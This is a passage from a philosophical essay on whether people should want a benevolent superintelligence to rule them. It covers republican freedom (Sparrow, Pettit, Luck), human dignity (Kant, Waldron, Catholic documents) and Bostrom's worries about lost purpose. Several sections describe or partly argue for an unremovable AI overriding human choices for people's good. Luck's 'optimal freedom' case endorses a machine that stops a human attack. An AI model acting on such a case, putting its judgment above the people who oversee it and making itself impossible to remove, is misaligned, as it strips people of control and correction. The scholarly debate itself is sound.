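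4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes the fourth premise from his opponents, who try to make AI friendly because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to restrain it. If people could reliably restrain it, its friendliness would matter much less, so the need for friendliness is evidence that the machine would be a master.

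Asimov's Machines would count as masters too, even though hardly anybody knows they govern. Pettit holds that people can be subject to a power they have never heard of. If they find out about it later, they will realise they were less free than they thought.

Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. This answers the most obvious defence of a benevolent machine, that it would interfere only for people's own good. Freedom has to be resilient, meaning that it would survive if the more powerful party changed its mind. Pettit's 1997 book calls power arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected. A benevolent machine's power can fit this definition even though it tracks people's interests, because nothing forces it to do so. The machine may also go by its own view of their interests, when the book requires theirs.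 Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which removes the apparent exception for power that tracks people's interests.

Another defence is that the machine would consult people first. They would decide what they wanted, and the machine would work out how to achieve it. Sparrow partly accepts this, because people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says a government is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". It has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept and lose power if it fails to convince them. In the last resort, they can overthrow it. A superintelligence might grant every request, but if nobody could remove it, people would be relying on its goodwill. Republicans usually respond to an institution that is too powerful by reforming it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that this remedy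 "loses its target" when the power comes from the gap in ability.

Sparrow also suggests that people living under such a machine would try to guess what it wanted, avoid displeasing it, and find it harder to make plans because they could not be sure how it would respond. He thinks many women and many employees will recognise this from their own lives. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, so he does not think freedom must outweigh everything else. But he still considers the arrangement a threat, though its supporters present it as a promise.

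### "Would not" and "could not"

The last defence, and the hardest to answer, is that designers could build a machine that never wanted to harm people or change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He replies that such a machine *would not* turn against people but still could if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its will. People would be free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

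Sparrow suggests that such a machine may not be a real agent, and therefore may not be truly intelligent, because it cannot form certain desires. Even if it were, people probably could not impose those limits on a superintelligence. If they did, they would also lock in any mistakes they had made about what was good for them. He concludes that the machine's freedom and human freedom are in deep tension, because the more freely the machine can revise its aims, the more people depend on what it decides.

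The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Luck observes that most of us can't form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops us from being agents. Luck accepts that a machine might not be an agent if there were many more desires it couldn't form.

The distinction between "would not" and "could not" is also less sharp than it looks. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that a check inside a person's own mind can protect others, as long as it disables the person as a phobia does. A man too terrified of heights to climb a ladder has no power over someone on the roof, even though only his own mind stops him. A moral conviction does not count, because its holder could still interfere out of weakness of will or malice. But these are human failings, and a well-made machine might not have them. Its friendliness could be as hard to overcome as a person's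 phobia, and the machine could also endorse it.

If people somehow knew that the machine was perfectly and permanently friendly, they would have no good reason to fear or flatter it. They would pass the eyeball test, although by Sparrow's account they would still have a master. This suggests that masters are objectionable partly because they are dangerous, since even kind masters can fall ill, go bankrupt or leave their slaves to a cruel heir. Such a machine would not pose that danger. People's choices would still depend on someone else's will, but it is much less obvious how bad that alone is.

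In a similar puzzle about responsibility, Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who would step in if a person were about to choose differently, but who never needs to. Most people agree that the chooser is just as responsible as if nobody had been waiting. By analogy, a machine that never steps in may seem to take away no freedom. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers this comparison when discussing a human veto over a machine, where the veto is never used. It gives the republican answer that "what matters is whose work the idleness is". People still have their veto if they leave it unused because they are content, but they have lost it if the machine has made sure that it stays unused.

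The same paper notes that a veto people can use at any time and for any reason is itself an arbitrary power over the machine. If the machine were a being with a claim to freedom, people would be dominating it. Sparrow's tension would then be a conflict between two parties, each with a complaint.

In practice, probably nobody will be as certain of a machine's benevolence as this perfect case requires. Teslo doubts that people could establish it at all. If they can't, they have the ordinary reasons to fear a master as well as the republican objection to having one.

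### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. If people should not want anything to dominate them, and God would dominate them, then they should not want God to exist. Many people who admire republican freedom would be surprised that it commits them to this conclusion. The conclusion is a problem even for atheists, who can believe that there is no God and still think it would be good if there were.

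To avoid relying on any one religion, Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. For Swinburne, God's goodness follows from these properties. An all-knowing being knows which action is best, and a perfectly free being, which has no irrational influences, always does what it believes is best. This God might never intervene in the world, but the argument requires only that God could.

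Sparrow's answers to the three defences then apply to God as well. God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a benevolent dictator. God might consult people first, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed. God cannot want to do wrong, but believers still consider God an agent. And no one could pass the eyeball test with God. Luck even finds a hint of sympathy in Pettit, who wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described, though Luck grants this may have been a rhetorical flourish.

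A republican could accept the conclusion and hope that there is no God. Luck would rather give up the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least in its unqualified form. He imagines two futures to show why. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves. Despite its efforts, they become decadent and fearful, and they plan to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligence or soon will. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life everywhere. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. People have a master only in the second future, which Luck thinks is plainly better.

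Luck concludes that people should want *optimal freedom*, which is the most freedom they can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when doing so was right. The dominator would have to count the loss of freedom as a harm, so it would not act against every small wrong. Luck thinks it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

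The two futures show that freedom from domination does not outweigh everything else. Sparrow could agree, since he allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become pets. But Luck also claims that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the reason would not be the loss of freedom, provided that the right kind of agent caused it. The example doesn't support this claim, because a loss can be bad even when it is justified, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life.

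The machine in the example also prevents harm to others by protecting aliens from people. That is not paternalism, and even Mill would have allowed it, so the example does little to show whether a machine should be able to overrule people about their own lives. It also assumes that only a master nobody can remove could stop the attack, though Luck's decadent humans would have removed any other kind.

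"Optimal freedom" is a difficult idea for another reason. Luck is right that non-domination comes in degrees, but a machine that could interfere in every choice would not increase it by holding back from most of them. People would have more non-interference, but on Pettit's theory they would have no more non-domination, because they would still do everything with the machine's permission. To increase their freedom in his sense, the machine would have to give up some of its power irrevocably, for instance by putting parts of their lives beyond its own reach. It is far from clear whether a superintelligence could do that.

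### Parents and companies

Luck also argues from family life. Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that parents should be able to dominate their children. To prevent this, a society would have to take away parents' power to act against a child's interests with impunity, and children would then lose adequate care and the closeness they need. Parents should therefore dominate their children as little as they can, but some domination will remain. Luck suggests that if domination is acceptable in families, it may be acceptable elsewhere.

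Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and says that children are vulnerable in ways that can justify a power over them that nobody should have over adults. Another difference is that parents' power normally ends when the child grows up, and a good parent works towards that. People living under a superintelligence might never catch up with it, and would fall further behind as it improved itself. Neighbours, teachers and courts can also step in with parents, but nothing would have power over the machine.

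Gheaus's argument depends on children being unable to get the care they need in any less dominating way. To apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, someone would have to show that people could not have peace, medicine and plenty without a ruler they were unable to remove. That may turn out to be true, but the comparison with parents gives no reason to think so. If a weaker machine that people could switch off would provide most of these things, Gheaus's standard would count against the stronger one.

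The comparison with God is imperfect because people have to build a superintelligence. Swinburne's God is necessarily good, whereas a machine is good only if its makers succeed in making it so. Hoping that God exists is harmless, since nobody has to decide whether God should exist. But the people who build a superintelligence impose it on everyone else, usually without asking. Luck says the question to focus on is whether a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and is not particularly confident that it would be.

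Unlike God, a machine may also have an owner who might change its settings. In a 2025 exchange about AI advisers that would help people become who they want to be, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that someone could use them "to manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power". Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that the proposed design would rule out interference by third parties if developers honoured it. A republican would ask what happens if they don't. A user who can trust an adviser only because a company chooses to keep it trustworthy is in much the same position as the worker whose employer allows political opinions.

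### The objection that everybody already has a master

Several philosophers think nobody could ever have freedom as Pettit defines it. If they are right, Sparrow's argument fails, because people cannot lose a freedom they could never have.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None is strong enough to control him alone, but any two together could. All three are kind, and they have no plan to join forces. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because only the masters' goodwill protects him, and by Pettit's own principle goodwill is not enough.

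Everyone else is in a similar position, since the people around us could overpower any one of us if they acted together. The state can restrain them, but citizens must then be strong enough to restrain the state, which also makes them strong enough to overpower an individual. Simpson describes an Indian village where every resident has sincerely rejected caste. A Dalit (a member of the group once called "untouchable") can now use the common well without hesitation. Yet only the villagers' change of heart protects him, so on Pettit's theory he is no freer than before.

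Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue, and that people whose inner restraint is strong enough do not threaten anyone's freedom. A handoverist could say the same about a machine whose restraint was strong enough. Niko Kolodny raises a related objection in a 2023 book to which Pettit replies. Kolodny argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, and any group of people might form a common will, then domination is inescapable.

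Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* by distinguishing groups that *can* interfere from groups that might become able to. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her together, and two of them would like to. These two still do not dominate her unless each knows what the other wants and they have some plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a reasonably healthy society, neither could safely ask around to find the other.

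The opposite case is a Black customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. Every white customer knows that if one of them orders him out, the rest will support it. They dominate him as soon as he walks in, even if nobody says a word. Pettit's 2026 paper distinguishes domination, where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, from the mere possibility *that* such an agent will come into being, which is a risk to weigh by its probability. He adds that citizens can work together to check a government without being able to work together against a fellow citizen. Similarly, drivers can jointly keep to the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

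This reply saves the theory from absurdity but leaves the boundary rather vague. Lovett and Pettit concede that a slave might have good reason to fear a few masters who could easily join forces, even though, on their account, these masters do not yet dominate him. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible but that its requirement of protection is too vague to settle the matter.

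The vagueness hardly matters for the question about machines. The jogger is safe from her neighbours because they would find it difficult and dangerous to discover one another's wishes and agree on a plan. A single superintelligence has no such difficulty, because it knows its own aims and can make a plan at any time. Having several superintelligences might not protect people either, since the members of Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" could probably learn one another's intentions very quickly. That would make them more like the customers in the café than the jogger's neighbours. So the distinction that preserves republican freedom among people also explains why a superintelligence would threaten it more than other humans do.

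A more modest version of Simpson's point still holds. Everyone lives with some domination, by employers, landlords, relatives or officials, and a benevolent machine might end a good deal of it. It could protect the Dalit at the well and the worker who writes to the newspaper. A woman who has spent years at the mercy of a violent husband might gladly live under a distant, kindly machine instead, and it would be strange to tell her that she had become less free. A republican can grant that her life is much better and still regret that she lives under the machine's power, because people can join together against husbands and employers, and have changed the law to limit their power, but could not do the same to the machine.

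### Whether a machine can be a master

A flood can ruin a town, but it doesn't dominate the town, because it has no will. Whether a machine has one is a fair question, but Pettit's standard for agency is low. He counts any system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal across changing circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Even a team of lifeguards following set routines meets this standard. It doesn't require consciousness or feelings, so a superintelligence would qualify easily. Pettit also requires the dominating agent to know that it has the power to interfere, and it is hard to imagine a machine running a society without knowing that.

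A simpler machine might not be a master at all. Simpson remarks in passing that machines, unlike humans, may one day protect people without intending to. A system might, for example, block assaults automatically under fixed rules. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being present, and such a system might work the same way. But somebody would write and update the rules. Lovett and Pettit hold that social structures dominate people only in a derived sense, by giving some people power over others, and the same would apply to a machine without a will. Its owners would then be the masters. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power.

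Kolodny instead thinks the real complaint against having a master is about *subordination*, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, only individual human beings can outrank someone in this way, and it is "a kind of category mistake" to think a person could be inferior to a collective body such as a state. If this is also true of machines, a superintelligence could rule the world without making anyone inferior to it, though the people who controlled it might well make others inferior to themselves. People who find the idea of being kept as pets degrading would then have to explain what makes it degrading other than the danger or the rank.

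## The case from human dignity and personhood

Someone may dislike the thought of living as a pet for reasons other than danger or low rank. A family can love its dog, pay for expensive veterinary care and never hurt it, but the dog still lives as a pet. Theories of human dignity are meant to explain what a person in that position would lack. According to these theories, a system could look after people extremely well and still treat them as the wrong kind of thing.

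### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something else of equal worth can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing with dignity, which is "raised above all price". *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (Waldron, 2009) quotes Kant's conclusion that only morality, and humanity in so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Kant also demanded that people always treat one another as ends and never merely as means.

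A system that respected human dignity could not decide by counting lives alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law allowing its air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006 because killing the passengers would violate their dignity, even if they were certain to die anyway. Waldron thinks the decision is admirable and possibly right. A machine that followed it would sometimes let more people die than necessary, and anyone who wants a benevolent system to save as many lives as possible will regard that as a fault.

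Kant's demand also limits how a system may benefit people. Kant valued people as beings who set their own ends. The humanoids set Underhill's ends for him, even though their only purpose is human welfare and they don't use him for anything else. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argued that nobody can do another sane adult good by forcing a gift on them, because a benefit has to fit the recipient's own idea of happiness. In a 1793 essay, he called a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for his children the greatest despotism imaginable.

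A system that gave people only what they asked for would meet this objection, but perhaps people should not ask for everything. In a passage that Waldron calls priggish, Kant told his readers to be no one's lackey and to refuse favours they could do without. Waldron also discusses Elizabeth Anderson's suggestion that Kant extended the aristocrat's idea of honour to everybody. A person of honour would not trade independence for any material gain. On this view, a people that gave up self-government for plenty would be giving away something that should never be traded. The argument has some force against handover, but applied strictly it would also condemn people who accept bosses and doctors' orders for the sake of comfort and safety, and few would call that dishonourable.

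Kant's word was *Würde*, which is closer to "worth" than the English "dignity" is. Waldron thinks the difference matters because we should protect, treasure and perhaps produce more of something that has great value, whereas we should respect and defer to someone who has a high status. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, likewise argues that the moral importance of humanity is a status and that "value" is a misleading word for it.

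This distinction explains the pet comparison better than danger or rank does. The humanoids value people as a museum values its paintings, and keep them safe and clean. They have no sense that Underhill's refusal should decide whether he keeps his tools. A machine could love humanity more than any person ever has and still make the same mistake.

### A rank that everyone holds

Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks modern human dignity is noble rank extended to everyone. He borrows Gregory Vlastos's comparison of modern society to a caste society with only one caste, a very high one. The law once treated an assault on a prince as a kind of sacrilege and a nobleman's house as a fortress, and it is now supposed to treat everyone's body and home the same way.

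Since this rank is largely a legal one, Waldron looks at how law treats the people who hold it. Law mostly relies on people to learn the rules and apply them to their own conduct, unlike a farmer herding cows with a cattle prod. Often it also leaves them to work out what a rule requires, as when it tells drivers to go at a reasonable speed in fog. In a dispute, both sides can present their case to a tribunal that has to answer their arguments, a hearing that officials do not owe to a rabid animal or a dilapidated house.

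Underhill's doors fall short of this standard because they leave him no rule to obey. A superintelligence would have good reason to govern this way, since preventing an offence works better than forbidding it. If it respected people's rank in Waldron's sense, it would publish rules and let people break some of them, and it would have to accept accidents and crimes it could have stopped. The victims might not think that preserving everyone's dignity justified the harm they suffered.

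If a superintelligence could predict everything a person would say at a hearing and weigh it more carefully than any judge, the hearing would add no information. It would still let the person decide which complaints to press and which to drop, and people sometimes change their minds while arguing. But if nothing they could say would alter the result, the hearing would only appear to give them a say in it.

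Waldron compares human dignity with the dignity of a judge. A judge has a gown and a formal title, and can punish contempt of court. Poland's constitution requires that judges' pay be "consistent with the dignity of their office". But a judge's status also includes a job, with powers and responsibilities. Byerley, the world leader in Asimov's story, keeps his title, but the Machines make the decisions. If Waldron's comparison is sound, a machine that was unfailingly polite to people but left them nothing to decide would preserve only the lesser part of their dignity.

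This power may be very small. Waldron cites the American judge Learned Hand, who imagined being "ruled by a bevy of Platonic guardians", the philosopher-rulers of Plato's *Republic*. Hand knew that his own vote settled nothing, but said that under such rulers he would miss the sense of a common venture. His view helps Teslo's case for self-determination, because that case then doesn't depend on any one voter steering the country. However, if only the feeling of taking part matters, a clever machine could provide it by holding elections that changed nothing.

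Waldron's history suggests that a superintelligence would not push human beings down a rank merely by existing. Christian thinkers placed stones, plants, beasts, humans, angels and God in an ascending order of dignity, and everything within a rank was equal. People who believed in angels did not conclude that human beings had no dignity. A superintelligence would pose more of a problem for the political theorist George Kateb's view. As Debes explains, Kateb holds that individuals have a special status and that the human species also has a "stature" beyond comparison with that of other species. Machines could end humanity's claim to be incomparable, but each person would keep the same status.

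### Worth as a gift

In Catholic teaching, human beings have dignity because God made them in his image and intends them for fellowship with him. No machine could affect either fact. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, concludes from this that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievement. On this view, Gay would have the same worth even if she were the worst violinist in Two Rivers, with or without the humanoids.

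Pope Leo XIV then devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Vatican, 2026) on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. The choice of date places AI within the Church's teaching on labour, which treats work as part of a worker's dignity as well as a source of income.

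Earlier documents set limits that would apply to a benevolent system. Waldron quotes section 27 of *Gaudium et Spes*, a constitution issued by the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s. It condemns working conditions that treat people "as mere instruments of gain rather than as free and responsible persons". Machines that ended drudgery would remove those conditions, but that alone would not give anyone the responsibility the council had in mind. The section also condemns "attempts to coerce the will itself", which is a fair description of what happens in the humanoids' operating room.

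This account makes dignity very secure, but a system built on it would be quite strict. John Paul II's encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995) rejects euthanasia outright. A machine guided by it would refuse to help a dying patient who asked clearly and repeatedly for death, however well it understood the request. A machine that put autonomy first might help the same patient die. Both could sincerely describe their response as respect for the patient's dignity.

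### Worth that cannot be lost

The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2008 that writers on dignity contradict themselves. He said they claim both that slavery takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can take it away.

Waldron answers with the case of a free man enslaved by mistake. The man is in chains, but because he is legally free, others ought to release him. Human dignity can work in the same way, as a status a person has even when others fail to honour it. This removes the contradiction but leaves open what honouring someone's dignity involves.

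One view links human dignity to decent conditions of life. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that workers should earn enough for "an existence worthy of human dignity". *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, considers more than food and housing. It describes moral, social and existential kinds of dignity that people can lose, in addition to a dignity that nobody can lose. Existential dignity is at risk when people seem to lack nothing essential but still cannot live with peace, joy or hope.

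For the philosopher Michael Rosen, dignity is also a matter of *treatment*, which Debes describes as a separate strand in Rosen's account. In this sense, to treat people with dignity is to respect their dignity. People can therefore suffer an indignity even in good conditions, for instance when a nurse in an excellent hospital talks over a patient's head. A machine could probably learn to avoid this, since it has endless patience and could give Underhill taps he can turn.

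*Recognition* requires more. Stephen Darwall uses "recognition respect" to mean giving a fact about someone its proper weight when deciding how to act. A system that let Underhill do as he liked only because it predicted he would be happier that way would not respect him in this sense, and if it later stopped him, its reasoning would give it no grounds to apologise. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought the most effective reply to an insult was usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". That reply claims equal standing, which such a system would not take into account.

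Joel Feinberg made a related point in 1970 by imagining Nowheresville, a place full of kind and generous people who have no concept of a right. They help one another constantly, but nobody can claim anything as their due. If the help stops, they can be disappointed but cannot complain that anyone has wronged them. Feinberg suggested that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". A benevolent machine could make people very comfortable and still leave them, like the residents of Nowheresville, unable to claim that comfort as their due.

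This complaint overlaps with the republican one but has a different remedy. Sparrow wants people to be able to remove the ruler, while the people Feinberg describes need someone to accept that they have claims, which even a machine that nobody could remove might do.

One can reasonably doubt that a machine can recognise anyone. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that AI systems have no consciousness or feelings and are "dark inside". If that is also true of future systems, their conduct expresses no opinion of people, and being at their mercy would be no more insulting than being at the mercy of the weather. But recognition in Darwall's sense concerns how a fact counts in a decision, which does not obviously require feelings. A system with no inner life could still treat a person's refusal as final. Designers could build that in, though the system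 would then sometimes have to let people harm themselves.

### Whether depending on machines is an indignity

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependence is a normal part of human life, since everyone begins as an infant and many people end up frail or ill. She thinks the many people who find it humiliating to need help with everything are mistaken. In her view, everyone is "some mother's child", and a person's claim to care and respect does not rest on being able to manage alone. John Paul II argued similarly in section 19 of *Evangelium Vitae* against measuring dignity by a person's ability to communicate. Such a measure, he wrote, leaves no place for people who are "radically dependent" on others.

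Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) traces embarrassment about receiving help back to Aristotle, who admired a great-souled man ashamed to receive benefits because receiving them marks a person as inferior. MacIntyre regards this self-sufficiency as an illusion. People learn to think for themselves only because parents, teachers and friends look after them and correct them. They belong to networks of giving and receiving, and they often repay what they owe to someone other than the person who helped them, as when a son who neglected to thank his mother sits up all night with a sick neighbour.

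Part of this argument applies to a whole species that depends on machines. If Sesha Kittay has full dignity while needing help with everything, then so would eight billion people in the same position. Critics who say that humanity would be undignified merely because it could no longer feed or defend itself imply the same about many disabled people.

MacIntyre's reasons for thinking dependence can be *good* apply less well to dependence on machines. The people in his networks receive help at some times and give it at others. A benevolent system would give help constantly, and it is hard to see what it would need in return. People might still care for one another, but they would not have to if a machine were always available and did it better. Dependence on machines could therefore reduce the mutual dependence through which, MacIntyre thinks, people learn some of the most important virtues.

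Kittay pays close attention to carers, mostly women, who often give up income and rest to do this work. Machines that shared the work could free them from exhaustion without replacing their affection. Kittay also does not argue that carers should make every decision. Disabled people who have campaigned for the right to take their own risks were rejecting control much more than help.

### Machines with more of what makes a person

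Debes notes that philosophers have most often based dignity on autonomy or the capacity for rational choice. For Kant, any rational being capable of morality would have dignity, whether or not it is human. But if reason gives people a higher moral status than dogs, a machine that reasons far better than people might have a higher status than they do, and might be entitled to treat them much as people treat dogs.

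Allen Buchanan examined this possibility for biologically enhanced humans in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), but his argument applies equally to machines. He holds that moral status has a threshold. Any being that can respond to reasons and answer for what it does is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. A brilliant lawyer can give and answer reasons much better than a mediocre one, but both are equally persons. Buchanan thinks that people who fear a status higher than personhood should explain what it would consist of and why greater ability would produce it.

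Jeff McMahan is less confident. In "Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement", published the same year, he takes seriously the possibility of beings as far above people as people are above animals. Mental capacities come in degrees, and if there is one threshold between dogs and people, it is unclear what rules out a second, higher one. It would be suspiciously convenient if the last threshold lay just below the average human adult. People may also be badly placed to judge, just as a dog could not understand the difference that reason makes.

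Neither Buchanan nor McMahan proves his position. Buchanan's is stronger if status depends on being answerable to others, because a person who can be held to account doesn't seem to need a more powerful kind of accountability to have full status. McMahan's is stronger if status depends on how rich or complex a mind is. Both have trouble accounting for the status of people whose capacities fall below the threshold, such as Sesha Kittay. Waldron tries to solve part of this problem with John Locke's remark that children are not born in a state of equality but are born *to* it, like heirs to a title. This works for most infants, but much less well for someone who will never reason as an adult does.

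A theory that bases dignity on being human avoids all of this, and gives machines no status, whatever they are like. But its defenders must explain why belonging to a species should matter so much. Catholic teaching offers an explanation, but only believers can use it.

Vallor would object to an earlier step in the argument. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. AI has since become much better at solving problems, but this does not answer her objection, because being better at tasks does not make something more of a person. If she is right, machines could outscore people on every test without reaching the first threshold, let alone a second. But her objection would not apply to machines that did have those capacities.

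### Persons in law

Legal personality is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, and it has never depended on having a mind. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand all have it. He separates two reasons for granting it. The *instrumental* reason is convenience, such as allowing a company to own property and be sued. The *inherent* reason is that the being matters in its own right.

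Chesterman thinks neither reason yet justifies making AI systems legal persons. He argues that states could do so, but they do not have to and should not. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Chesterman replies that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell crash victims to seek compensation from the car, which would own nothing. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

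Chesterman expects that superintelligence might eventually reverse the question, so that people have to ask whether machines will recognise *them*. He doubts whether humanity "will still control the pen" and decide who counts. Benevolent machines would presumably still treat people as legal persons in some sense, but well-meaning protectors have weakened that status before. Under the old English doctrine of coverture, the law treated husband and wife as one person, the husband, and a married woman generally could not own property or make contracts for herself. In the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that most of these restrictions were for her protection and benefit.

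A similar change could happen without anyone denying human worth. Courts already treat some adults as unable to manage their affairs. If most contracts became too complex for any human to understand, it might be reasonable to conclude that all humans needed a guardian. They would still be persons under Buchanan's threshold, but that would not rule out guardianship, since children are persons and have guardians.

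### When dignity overrules the person who has it

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned a living in the early 1990s by letting nightclub customers throw him onto an air bed. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these events. Wackenheim won in a lower court, but in 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban. It held that using a disabled person as a projectile offended human dignity, even though he was paid, had consented and was kept safe by protective clothing.

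Wackenheim took the case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant that derives human rights from dignity. He argued that there was no other work for him in France, that dignity consisted in having a job, and that the ban had taken his job away. In July 2002 the committee found against him. It treated the case as a question of discrimination and concluded that France had an objective reason for the ban, which was to protect public order, including human dignity. The ruling allowed France to ban dwarf-throwing but did not require other countries to do so.

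Wackenheim and the French court both appealed to dignity, but he meant supporting himself by a choice of his own, while the court meant something he shared with everyone and could not waive. The ban is easier to defend if its purpose was to protect other people with dwarfism from a spectacle that encouraged contempt for them. In that case it was not paternalism, and Waldron's theory gives it some support, because a society that gives everyone a high rank has reason to object to a show that presents one group as objects to throw. If the purpose was to protect Wackenheim from himself, he had good reason to feel humiliated by the officials' defense of his dignity.

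The case should worry anyone who hopes to make a benevolent system safe by telling it to protect human dignity. Such a system could enforce Kant's advice against servility, close degrading workplaces before their workers had found anything better, and forbid Wozniak to live as a family pet even if he still wanted to. It would be deciding for people in the name of dignity, which is what most people who appeal to dignity want to prevent.

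### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that the word means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. *Dignity at the Limit* quotes her charge that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or "mere slogans", and traces such contempt back to Arthur Schopenhauer. If she is right, we can say everything worth saying about Underhill by describing his choices and the machines' refusal to respect them. Wackenheim's case supports her view, since both sides appealed to dignity and the word did not help settle the dispute.

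Waldron replies that Macklin and Pinker mostly dislike the conservative conclusions that some Catholics draw from dignity and have little interest in what the word means. That may be true, but it does not show that they are wrong. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* takes the middle position that dignity has a proper role in arguments about rights but is not their foundation.

A better reply comes from cases in which autonomy is missing. Suppose care workers dress up a contented man with advanced dementia and photograph him for a joke. They wrong him, even though they override no choice he can make, he never finds out, and he may even enjoy the attention. Macklin could say that they fail to respect him as a person, since her formula includes respect for persons. But then "respect for persons" covers more than autonomy and means what other people mean by "dignity".

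The humanoids' operation on Sledge is a similar case. He refuses it beforehand, so autonomy is enough to explain why it is wrong. Afterwards he is grateful, and a machine that considered only his present wishes would find nothing to put right. Someone who believes in dignity can say that he is still owed an apology and, if possible, his old mind back, even though he would now refuse both.

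## The case that people would lose their purpose

Gay would still have the same reason to give up the violin even if a machine recognised people's rights and would step down if they voted against it. People who worry about purpose think everyone could end up like her: free, respected and comfortable, but with nothing to do that anyone else depended on. The AI company employee Teslo met in San Francisco sounded to her as if someone had already settled what humans "would be for" and decided it was not much.

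### Shallow and deep redundancy

Nick Bostrom, who became famous for writing about how superintelligence could go wrong, supposes in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that people develop it safely and use it well. They then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates two problems, according to Hammerton's (2024) review of the same title. In *shallow redundancy*, people no longer need to work because machines do all the jobs. In *deep redundancy*, they no longer need to do anything as a means to something else, including keeping fit and educating themselves.

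Bostrom considers shallow redundancy "relatively superficial". His remedy is a leisure culture that would prepare people for hobbies, conversation, art, nature and spiritual life instead of employment, and he describes historical precedents for it. The proposal is easy to understand because most people already have things they would rather do than their jobs, but how people fare without the need to work is an empirical question.

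Deep redundancy is harder to deal with because many leisure activities also have a practical point. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes how Bostrom considers shopping, exercise and learning, and finds that much of what people think they value for its own sake, they value in large part for its practical results. Someone who enjoys shopping for clothes partly enjoys finding ones that suit her. If a machine always knew better than she did what would suit her, she would get worse clothes by shopping for them herself. Tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and a machine could edit new knowledge straight into her brain. Udell concludes in *David Udell's Shortform* that it would then be "just masochism" to study in order to learn.

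In the most disturbing example, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that builds a perfect substitute for a parent. As The Independent quotes him, you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". A father who reads to his daughter for her sake would have a reason to let the machine read to her instead. If he kept reading to her because he enjoyed it, he would be putting his own pleasure slightly ahead of her good.

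This conclusion depends on what the daughter wants. The Independent lists a child's drawing for her parents among the few things a machine could not improve on. A machine could draw a much better horse, but the parents want the one their child drew. The daughter may likewise want her father to read to her, even if the nanny reads better. Designers could make the nanny so lovable that she stopped caring who read, but then the machine itself would have made her father redundant, which a benevolent system would have good reason not to do.

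### What Bostrom thinks would remain

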